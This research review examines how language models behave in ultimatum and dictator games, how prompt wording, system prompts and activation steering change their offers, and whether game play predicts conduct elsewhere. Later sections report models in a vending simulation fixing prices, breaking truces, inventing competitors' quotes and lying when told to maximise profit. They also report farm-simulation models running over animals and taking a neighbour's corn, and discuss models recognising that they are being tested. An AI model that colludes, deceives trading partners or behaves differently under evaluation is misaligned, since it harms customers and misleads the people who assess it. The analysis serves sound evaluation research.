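The right answer depends on how the model interprets the prompt's purpose. When a prompt describes a $10 ultimatum game and asks for an offer, the model may answer as a player with its own money, an adviser to a client, an actor playing a typical person or a student solving a textbook problem.

| How the model reads the prompt | Wording that suggests this | A good answer |
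|---|---|---|
| Player with its own money | "How much do you propose?" | Whatever fits the model's own aims and its guess about the responder |
| Adviser | "How much should I propose?" | Whatever serves the client: about $4 against a person if the client wants money, but far less against a program that accepts anything |
| Simulated person | "Respond as if you are human" | What people offer, ideally with the same spread |
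| Student | "What does game theory predict?" | The smallest positive amount |

A model's answer depends on its own values only when it is playing the game. A student asked what a purely self-interested player would offer in the ultimatum game is correct to say one cent, whether the student is selfish or kind.

Researchers' prompts often mix these readings. Li and Shirado told their models "You are participating in a game", which makes the model a player. One prompt in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) tells the model to act as "a human decision maker" but also to find the solutions it likes most, so the answer could be a simulated person's choice or the model's own preference. Polachek and colleagues asked for a human answer in a prompt that also spelled out the textbook solution.

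### Whose money the model divides

Araujo and Uhlig compared playing with advising in *How does AI distribute the pie?*. In half of their proposer prompts, the model had the money and had to say how much it would offer. In the other half, a user had the money and asked for advice. The other player was either a person or another AI, and the stake was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The researchers ran each combination 50 or 100 times and asked for a short rationale with each answer.

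The first two columns of figures below are percentages of the pie, and the last two are changes in percentage points. Changes smaller than 2 points are not statistically significant.

| Model | Average offer | Minimum acceptable offer | Change in offer when advising a person | Change in offer when the responder is human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.23 | −10.2 | +6.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 | −1.1 | −23.6 |
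| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 33.1 | 16.5 | −12.8 | +27.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 | −71.6 | −1.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 | +0.9 | +6.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 | −5.3 | +12.9 |

GPT-5 mini was closest to the own-payoff benchmark in both roles. Two of the small models gave away more than half the pie on average. Higher stakes lowered four models' offers, raised Gemma's and did not change GPT-5 mini's.

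Llama 3.3 70B's average offer of 44% resembles human offers, but it combines very different answers. The paper doesn't list these separately, but the offers below fit its regression estimates, sample sizes and overall average almost exactly.

| Stake | Playing against an AI | Playing against a person | Advising someone who faces an AI | Advising someone who faces a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
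| $100 | 100% | 100% | 1% | 10% |
| $1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $10,000 | no data | 0% | 0.01% | 50% |

If this reconstruction is right, Llama's advice to anyone facing an AI was to offer $1, whatever the stake. When it played for itself, it gave away nearly everything until the stake reached $10,000, at which point it offered a person nothing. At that stake its advice was more generous than its own play, the reverse of the average result. It's hard to think of a stable preference that would produce this table.

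Some of the 100% offers may result from misunderstandings. The prompt uses "distribute" for dividing the whole sum, but the answer form uses it for the other player's share, so a model that entered the whole sum would appear to give everything away. But the advising prompts had the same ambiguity and didn't produce such offers.

The advising and playing prompts also differ in more than the model's role. The advising prompts begin "I need your help with an economic problem" and ask how much the user *should* propose. The playing prompts have no such opening and ask how much the model *does* propose. The phrase "economic problem" may lead the model to give the textbook answer, as a student would, so Llama's fall of 72 points could reflect this wording as well as the change from player to adviser.

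As responders, five of the six models had a lower minimum acceptable offer when they acted for a person. The exception was Llama 3.2 3B, whose minimum rose by about 30 points. Gu found the opposite in five consumer chatbots, which all had minimums 11 to 26 points higher when they acted for a person. The chatbots also offered 4 to 25 points more to human responders than to AI ones.

Gu concludes that repeated training on human feedback has made the chatbots behave as if they were human. The larger offers to people don't require that explanation, because even a selfish proposer would offer more to people, who reject low offers. The higher demands are harder to explain as service to a client who wants money, since refusing a positive offer leaves the client with nothing. The chatbots may have been protecting the client's dignity instead. That would fit Niszczota and Antoniou's finding that people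 judge a rejection much the same whether a person or a model makes it.

### How much money the models gave up

Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much of the available payoff each proposer lost. They assumed that a human responder accepts any offer of at least 25% and rejects anything lower. For an AI responder, they used the average minimum offer that the same model had set as a responder, with the same stake and types of player.

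If the responder's minimum is *m* out of 100, the most a proposer can keep is 100 − *m*. The share of payoff forgone is:

(100 − *m* − amount the proposer actually gets) / (100 − *m*)

Against a person, the most a proposer can keep is 75. An offer of 50 leaves the proposer with 50, so the loss is 25/75, or 33%. An offer of 20 counts as rejected, so the loss is 100%. A very generous proposer and a very stingy one therefore score as equally bad at making money on this measure, which is reasonable if the assumed minimum acceptable offer is right.

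On this measure, Llama 3.3 70B gave up about 96% of the payoff when it played against an AI, because it gave most of the money away. GPT-5 mini gave up only 8% against an AI but about 60% against a person. Its offers to people averaged roughly 18%, and many fell below the assumed minimum.

The fixed minimum of 25% is a crude assumption. Some people accept 20% and others reject 30%, so a selfish proposer may do best by offering about 40%. Yet the formula counts that offer as a loss of 20%. It also counts every offer of 24% as a total loss, although many people would accept it.

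Using a model's average minimum causes a different problem, because it can make close to textbook play score as a near-total failure. When GPT-5 mini advised someone facing an AI, it recommended offering a little under 1% on average. As the AI responder, its average minimum was about 0.8%, yet the paper reports that this advice gave up 96% of the payoff. Most of the recommended offers must have fallen just short of the average minimum, and the formula counts an offer as rejected even if it is only a fraction of a cent too low.

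DeepSeek's advice to people facing an AI was to offer 10% at every stake. When DeepSeek played the AI responder, the lowest offer it would accept averaged about 27% at $10 and fell to 13% at $10,000, so at every stake it would have rejected the offer it recommended. A model may therefore make a low offer because it wrongly predicts what the responder will accept, even when the responder is a copy of itself.

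Gu reports that consumer chatbots gave up 25 to 63% of the feasible payoff. Their average offers were close to what people offer, so people playing as they usually do would give up much of the same payoff.

### Politeness, fear of rejection and stated reasons

Araujo and Uhlig suggest that training on human feedback explains the offers above half. They think this training, which rewards models for being helpful and polite, may over-correct until a model can't bargain well for a profit-seeking company. They call this explanation plausible but didn't test it, because they had no versions of the models from before that training. GPT-5 mini is also a trained assistant, so such training can't be enough to produce this generosity.

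The abstract of the revised *How does AI distribute the pie?* attributes the offers above half to the risk of rejection and no longer lists forgone payoff as a main result. On this account, the models offered more than half to avoid rejection, not out of kindness. They offered more than they needed to, since people almost always accept half and raising an offer from 50% to 68% barely reduces the risk of rejection.

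Taken at face value, the models' written rationales support this account. In many of them, rejection is the main danger and fairness is a way to avoid it. Mistral, advising a person who faced an AI, recommended keeping $1 and giving away $9 to make a non-zero payoff more likely. GPT-5 mini used backward induction more often in its rationales, writing in one that "offering 1% maximizes our return."

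Araujo and Uhlig warn that a rationale doesn't reliably show how a model arrived at its offer. Some rationales also contained errors in game theory, such as describing the ultimatum game as zero-sum or applying tit-for-tat to a game with one round. The researchers list another mistake, the claim that a very generous split is a Nash equilibrium, but this claim can be true. If the responder would reject anything less than 90%, offering 90% is the proposer's best reply. Backward induction rules out that threat, so the split is a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one.

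The warning also applies to the paper's own argument about copying. Araujo and Uhlig dismiss the possibility that models merely copy answers from published experiments, because the rationales suggest that copying plays little or no role. But if rationales don't show where an offer came from, they can't rule out copying, since a model could recall a familiar split and then write a reason for it.

The experiment provides little evidence about frontier models. Five of the six models were small enough to run on a laptop, and the sixth was the small version of GPT-5. DeepSeek had 2,000 tokens (word fragments) for its rationale and answer, while the others had 200, so differences between DeepSeek and the others may come from room to reason. Repeated answers to the same prompt were also nearly identical. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,500 offers across only 15 combinations of stake and players, so its offers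 are closer to 15 independent observations than to 1,500.

### Changing the instructions

Even instructions that say nothing about selfishness can change how much a model gives. A system prompt is the standing text a company places before a user's message. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight system prompts on eight models in the dictator game, using ten neutral wordings of the task. Four of the prompts were long system prompts from the DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini chatbots.

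Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most models. DeepSeek's long system prompt made several models noticeably more generous, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. Grok's prompt had a similar effect on those two, while Claude's had no significant effect. So the effect of a new system prompt could be mistaken for a difference between model generations.

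Equal splits were still the most common result. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to half in all settings, but Gemini gave far more when the prompt used "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin" for the currency. Polachek and colleagues found a similarly odd effect in the ultimatum game. Nine of their ten models offered less when told they already had 493 rupees, although a fair-minded proposer with extra money would, if anything, offer more. Prior wealth had no significant effect on people.

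Direct instructions change play much more. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) had six models play 2,700 ultimatum games over $10 and told each player to be greedy, fair or selfless. A rejection led to another round, and both players got nothing if they hadn't agreed after five rounds.

Models usually followed the attitude they were assigned. In their opening proposals, models assigned a greedy attitude chose a greedy strategy 896 times out of 899, and those assigned a selfless attitude chose a generous one 740 times out of 899. These counts come from an October 2026 correction, which replaced a faulty analysis of the same question.

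The greedy players kept 60 to 64% of the pot on average, less than the 70% or more that Yadav and colleagues expected. The researchers suspect that training for cooperation limits how selfishly or selflessly a model can behave. However, the expected 70% was for opening proposals, while the 60 to 64% was what players kept after bargaining. A player who first asks for 70% and then concedes a little to get a deal would end up in the same range.

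Greedy players' opening proposals also missed their standard by more than fair players' did, so bargaining may not explain the whole gap. But the standards were the researchers' own estimates of how a greedy or selfless person would play. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't attribute the shortfall to later training, because they didn't compare the models with versions that had only been pretrained.

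### Changing the model's internal activity

Researchers can also change play without changing the prompt. Fan, Murugan and colleagues did this with Llama 3.3 70B as the responder in a 100-token ultimatum game (*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, 2026). Without intervention, the model accepted offers of about 30 tokens or more. When the prompt described it as altruistic, it accepted an offer of 10. When it was shown worked examples, its minimum ranged from about 10 to 40, depending on how many of the examples ended in acceptance.

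The researchers recorded the model's activations while it accepted or rejected various offers, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two cases apart. The probe identifies a direction in the activations that separates acceptance from rejection. By varying how much of that direction they added while the model ran, the researchers set the lowest offer it would accept at levels from about 30 to 60 tokens.

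Fan and colleagues call this direction altruism because they labelled accepted offers "high altruism" and rejected ones "low altruism". But homo economicus also accepts every positive offer, so the labels don't separate kindness from self-interest. The probe may also have learned to recognise large offers, since these are more likely to be accepted. The experiment shows that researchers can adjust how readily a model accepts offers, but it doesn't show that the direction represents concern for others.

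The same model's behaviour also differs between experiments. Llama 3.3 70B accepted offers of about 30% or more when it had to accept or reject specific offers here, but its average minimum was 10% when Araujo and Uhlig asked it to name one. The weights were nominally the same, so the difference probably comes mostly from the task.

### Recognising the game

A model may recognise the ultimatum game, and it may also recognise that someone is testing it, which could have a different effect. If it recognises the game in a real negotiation, it might use information about how people respond. If it recognises a test, it might give the answer it predicts the tester wants, which could be either the equilibrium or an equal split.

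DeepSeek-R1 recognised the game in an example that Polachek and colleagues published. The instructions never name the game, but the model's reasoning contains the phrase "this ultimatum game" and mentions earlier studies. Knowing about rejections led the model to offer more than the minimum, so recognition doesn't always make play more selfish. The instructions also welcomed participants to a "study of decision-making", so the model could easily tell that this was an experiment.

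Fan and colleagues looked for signs of recognition inside Llama. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. During the ultimatum game, the most active features concerned payoffs, game theory and negotiation. A less active feature concerned descriptions of experimental procedures and participants' tasks in research studies.

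This suggests that Llama represented the prompt partly as a research experiment, but it doesn't show that this affected its choices. Another language model wrote the feature labels, and a feature may be active only because the text resembles a research paper. Researchers could test for an effect directly by suppressing the feature and checking whether the model's minimum acceptable offer changed. Bin Tareaf found that a model's ability to identify an experiment didn't predict its play, which is another reason not to assume an effect.

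None of these experiments compares how the same model plays when it believes it is being tested and when it believes the money is real. Recognition is therefore a possible explanation for selfish answers, but it has little direct support so far.

### New readings and new values

A change in how models read the prompt could by itself produce a large drift in average giving. Suppose two models both give half the money when they read the dictator game as players and nothing when they read it as an exam question. If the older model reads it as a player 90% of the time, its average gift is 45%. If the newer one does so 40% of the time, its average gift is 20%. The average falls by more than half, even though both models give the same amounts under each reading.

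Researchers could separate the two explanations by stating in the prompt whose money it is, who will receive it and what the answer is for. If the newer model gives less only when the purpose is vague, a different interpretation of the prompt is the more likely explanation. If it also gives less when dividing real money between people with equal claims, a change of values becomes more plausible. The comparisons between model generations described earlier mostly used a single style of prompt, so they can't separate the two.

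Sensitivity to instructions doesn't show that a model has no values, since people respond to instructions too. The Indian villagers whose instructions Polachek and colleagues reused offered only 19%, but nobody would conclude from this that they had no sense of fairness. An experimenter who compared them with players elsewhere without accounting for the instructions, however, could easily conclude that they were unusually selfish. An experimenter could make the same mistake when comparing two generations of a model, even with an identical prompt, if the newer one takes the instructions more literally.

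## Whether behaviour in games carries over to other tasks

A model could give away half the money under every wording of the dictator game and still cheat a customer. Across the wider literature, people's play in these games poorly predicts what they do elsewhere, although Li and Shirado cited a study in which people who cooperated in games also treated others better in real life.

### People inside and outside the laboratory

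*On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019) reports an experiment and a review of earlier studies that compared people's play in games with their behaviour outside them. According to *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023), the review found that only 39.7% of the correlations between the two were statistically significant, and that the average correlation was 0.14. At that average, play in a game accounts for about 2% of the variation between people in the other behaviour.

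In an experiment described in the working-paper version of Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), 363 people in London played seven one-shot games, including the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. On another day that week, each left the laboratory with £30 in cash and met an assistant. Some assistants asked for help carrying boxes or to borrow a phone. Others asked for donations to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's own research.

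Most people carried the boxes (88%) and lent the phone (70%), and 33% to 58% gave money, depending on the cause. The researchers calculated 48 correlations between choices in the games and behaviour in these encounters. Only one was significant at the 5% level, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. Most of the correlations between games were significant, so people behaved fairly consistently across games, but not between the games and the encounters. Likewise, a language model that cooperates in many different games may not cooperate in other tasks.

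With about 50 people in each encounter, a correlation had to reach roughly 0.28 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a weaker one.

Wang and Navarro-Martinez found a much stronger link when they made the game more like the situation they wanted to predict. Their participants played a version of the dictator game and, days later, met a charity collector on campus. Giving in the standard game correlated at 0.21 with donations to the collector. Replacing the other player with a charity didn't raise the correlation. But when participants also had to earn the money first, the correlation rose to about 0.58, and when they gave it to a collector at the laboratory door, it reached 0.65.

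None of these changes made the game better at predicting whether the same people would look into volunteering. The last version was also almost the same request as the one on campus, so the high correlation may reflect little more than people responding to the same request in the same way twice. If models resemble people in this respect, a dictator game might predict how a model divides a bonus between two employees, but not how it runs a shop.

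### Price agreements between vending machines

In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the start-up Andon Labs, a model gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine business. It negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers, and is scored on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another. According to TechFeed, the models know that their competitors are AIs, but human pseudonyms conceal which model runs which machine.

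Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed in July 2026. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi with $3,200. Vending Times reports that Opus 5 came first with $11,182, but TechFeed gives that figure as Opus 5's average in the single-player version.

All three sellers were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol then cut its own price to $2.14, according to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026). Suppose that customers always buy from the cheapest machine and split equally when prices are the same. At $2.15, each seller makes 65 cents on a third of the sales, or about 22 cents per customer. A seller who drops to $2.14 makes 64 cents on every sale until the others respond. The sellers are therefore in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and customers pay more when the sellers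 cooperate.

Opus 5 broke 11 such truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, which reports on Andon Labs' own post. In Affonso's abstract games, however, Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time, more than any OpenAI model. This difference isn't enough to conclude that Claude stops cooperating when it runs a business.

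The two results are hard to compare, though. Affonso tested versions 4.5 and 4.6 of Claude, not Opus 5, and gave them no goal. The counts of broken truces are also hard to interpret without knowing how many truces each model made, because a model that makes more truces has more to break.

Andon Labs also tested Claude Opus 4.6, one of the cooperative models in Affonso's games, which allows a closer comparison. Manthorpe (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model lied and cheated in the vending test when instructed to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". So the difference in behaviour can't come entirely from the newer model. It could still come from the instruction, the task or both. The instruction gave the model permission that players in an abstract game don't have.

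Manthorpe also reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation. If Opus 5 did too, it may have treated the other sellers as part of a game, though the abstract games have no real stakes either.

Keeping a price agreement isn't clearly the kinder choice. If competition would have brought the price down to $1.70, a floor of $2.15 costs the customer another 45 cents a bottle. A seller who kept every agreement would look perfectly cooperative in a prisoner's dilemma while overcharging every customer. A seller who cared about both customers and keeping promises would refuse to join the agreement.

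Opus 5's other conduct is stronger evidence of disregard for others. It invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers, and TechRepublic reports that it refunded customers only $8.54 across six Arena runs. A customer who has paid for a faulty drink is in much the same position as a sender in the trust game, because the seller already has the money and can choose whether to return it. Opus 5 also recognised that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but later proposed dividing up products or setting price floors. Ignorance of the law therefore doesn't explain its behaviour, though the instruction to maximise profit might.

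Claude's conduct in these simulations has not moved steadily in one direction either. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than its predecessors and did not deceive as they had, but also made less money. In June, Anthropic's Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

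### Paying to spare animals

A test without competitors or bargaining is easier to interpret. In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), a model drives two tractors on a simulated farm and has to bring in as much corn as it can. When an animal blocks the route, the tractor stops and the model chooses whether to drive over it, swerve or leave the pasture. Driving over the animal carries no penalty. Swerving usually uses 2 units of fuel, but about a fifth of the time it uses none. As in the dictator game, the model can give something up for a recipient that cannot respond.

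The sacrifice was small, because no tractor ran out of fuel. GPT-5.6 Terra, which killed the fewest animals, also harvested the most of its own corn. A tractor lost 10 units of fuel when it hit a rock, and every model avoided nearly all the rocks, so the models evidently understood the controls.

The researchers ran 30 shifts per model with each of two briefings. Both told the model to act as though the shift were real, and neither mentioned animals. One also listed morality, without defining it, as one of three things the team would be scored on. The table shows how often each model drove over an animal or a hay bale it could have avoided.

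| Model | Animals, with moral instruction (%) | Hay bales, with moral instruction (%) | Animals, without moral instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4 | 70 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9 | 1 | 84.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4 | 92 | 100.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5 | 95 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4 | 97 | 91.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8 | 100 | not comparable |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7 | 100 | 100.0 |
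| Mistral Small | 88.8 | 100 | 92.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8 | 99 | 98.8 |

Sonnet 5's run without the moral instruction isn't comparable because its reasoning was effectively off. Opus 5 is missing from the HarvestBench results because a content filter left it without an answer in 26.5% of its encounters with animals. The results therefore can't show whether Opus 5, which broke the most truces, would also have killed the most animals.

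GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price floor in the Arena and immediately undercut it, but in the farm test it spared almost every animal when told that morality counted. It also spared almost every hay bale, so its low kill rate may reflect general caution about damage more than concern for animals.

GPT-5 mini cooperated far less than GPT-4o mini in Affonso's games, but it spared far more animals in the farm task. With the moral instruction, GPT-4o mini drove over 98.8% of the animals and GPT-5 mini about 5%. Part of this difference comes from reasoning, which GPT-4o mini can't do, but even with reasoning off, GPT-5 mini killed only 60.9%. A newer model can therefore cooperate less in games than its predecessor without showing less concern for others in other tasks.

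Brazilek and colleagues conclude that models that reason more are not more merciful. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the most reasoning per decision and killed 2.4% of the animals it met, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the second most and killed 38.7%. Within a single model, however, reasoning often made a large difference. With the moral instruction, turning reasoning on cut Haiku 4.5's kill rate from 94.3% to 4.5%. Sonnet 5's kill rate fell from 20.3% at low effort to 10.2% at high effort, while Opus 4.8's stayed at 0.6% throughout.

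Without the moral instruction, reasoning lowered kill rates by 8 points at most. In its written reasoning, Haiku described a pig as a living creature that a moral agent would avoid hurting when it had the instruction, but as "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free" when it didn't. Reasoning seems to have helped the model apply whatever criteria were in the prompt. In Affonso's games, which had no moral instruction, turning on Haiku's thinking hardly changed how often it cooperated.

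The effect of the moral instruction also depended on other details in the briefing. When the researchers removed the original briefing's four points about how the tractor works, Sonnet 5's kill rate fell from 18% to about 3% and Gemini's from 39% to about 4%. Adding a passage of the same length with no rules in it didn't bring Gemini's rate back up, so the shorter prompt didn't cause the drop.

Models might spare animals because they have guessed what the test measures. To check this, the researchers told Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 that they were being evaluated. Sonnet's kill rate fell from 19.0% to 10.1%, and Haiku's fell from 7.5% to 5.8%, which could easily be chance. When the researchers told them that the treatment of animals would be scored, both rates fell below 1%. The researchers take this as evidence that the models hadn't already guessed what was being measured. This reasoning holds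 for Sonnet and Haiku, but Terra and Sol were below 1% from the start, as we would expect of models that had guessed, although their transcripts contained no sign of it.

Four of the six models tested killed more animals when swerving used more fuel. Sonnet 5's kill rate rose from 17% when swerving used 1 unit of fuel to 38.7% when it used 8. This suggests those models were weighing the animal against the fuel, not just repeating a learned rule about being kind to animals.

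Even on the same farm, good behaviour in one respect didn't carry over to another. Every model took corn from the neighbour's field, and the moral instruction made no significant difference to how much. The researchers suggest this is because the tractor stopped to give the model a choice about each animal but not about the theft. Models also ranked differently on two tests of concern for animals. Brazilek and others had earlier tested whether models booking trips would avoid harm to animals that the user hadn't mentioned. Of the four models that took both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the booking test and worst on the farm.

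### A better test of transfer

To test whether play in games predicts other conduct, researchers would need to give the same models games and other tasks with the same goal instruction. In separate sets of runs, they could leave the goal unstated, tell the model to maximise its own balance, or tell it to act morally. If Claude still cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when told to maximise its balance, but cheated suppliers under the same instruction, the instruction alone couldn't explain the difference.

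The tasks outside the games should also make clear who gains from kindness. Refunding a customer is a better measure of kindness than keeping a price agreement, because the agreement helps competitors at the customer's expense. Researchers could move from the game to the shop one step at a time, as Wang and Navarro-Martinez did with charity. They might start with a simple choice between two prices, then add customers, suppliers and a long message history, and see at which step the model's behaviour changes.

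Correlating scores across models would probably not be enough to show whether behaviour in games carries over to other tasks. If the true correlation were as low as the human average of 0.14, a study would need about 400 models to have a good chance of detecting it, and many of those models would be closely related. With 20 models, only a correlation of about 0.44 or more would be statistically significant. Researchers could learn more by training copies of one model to be more or less generous in the dictator game, then checking whether the copies also differ in how readily they refund a customer.
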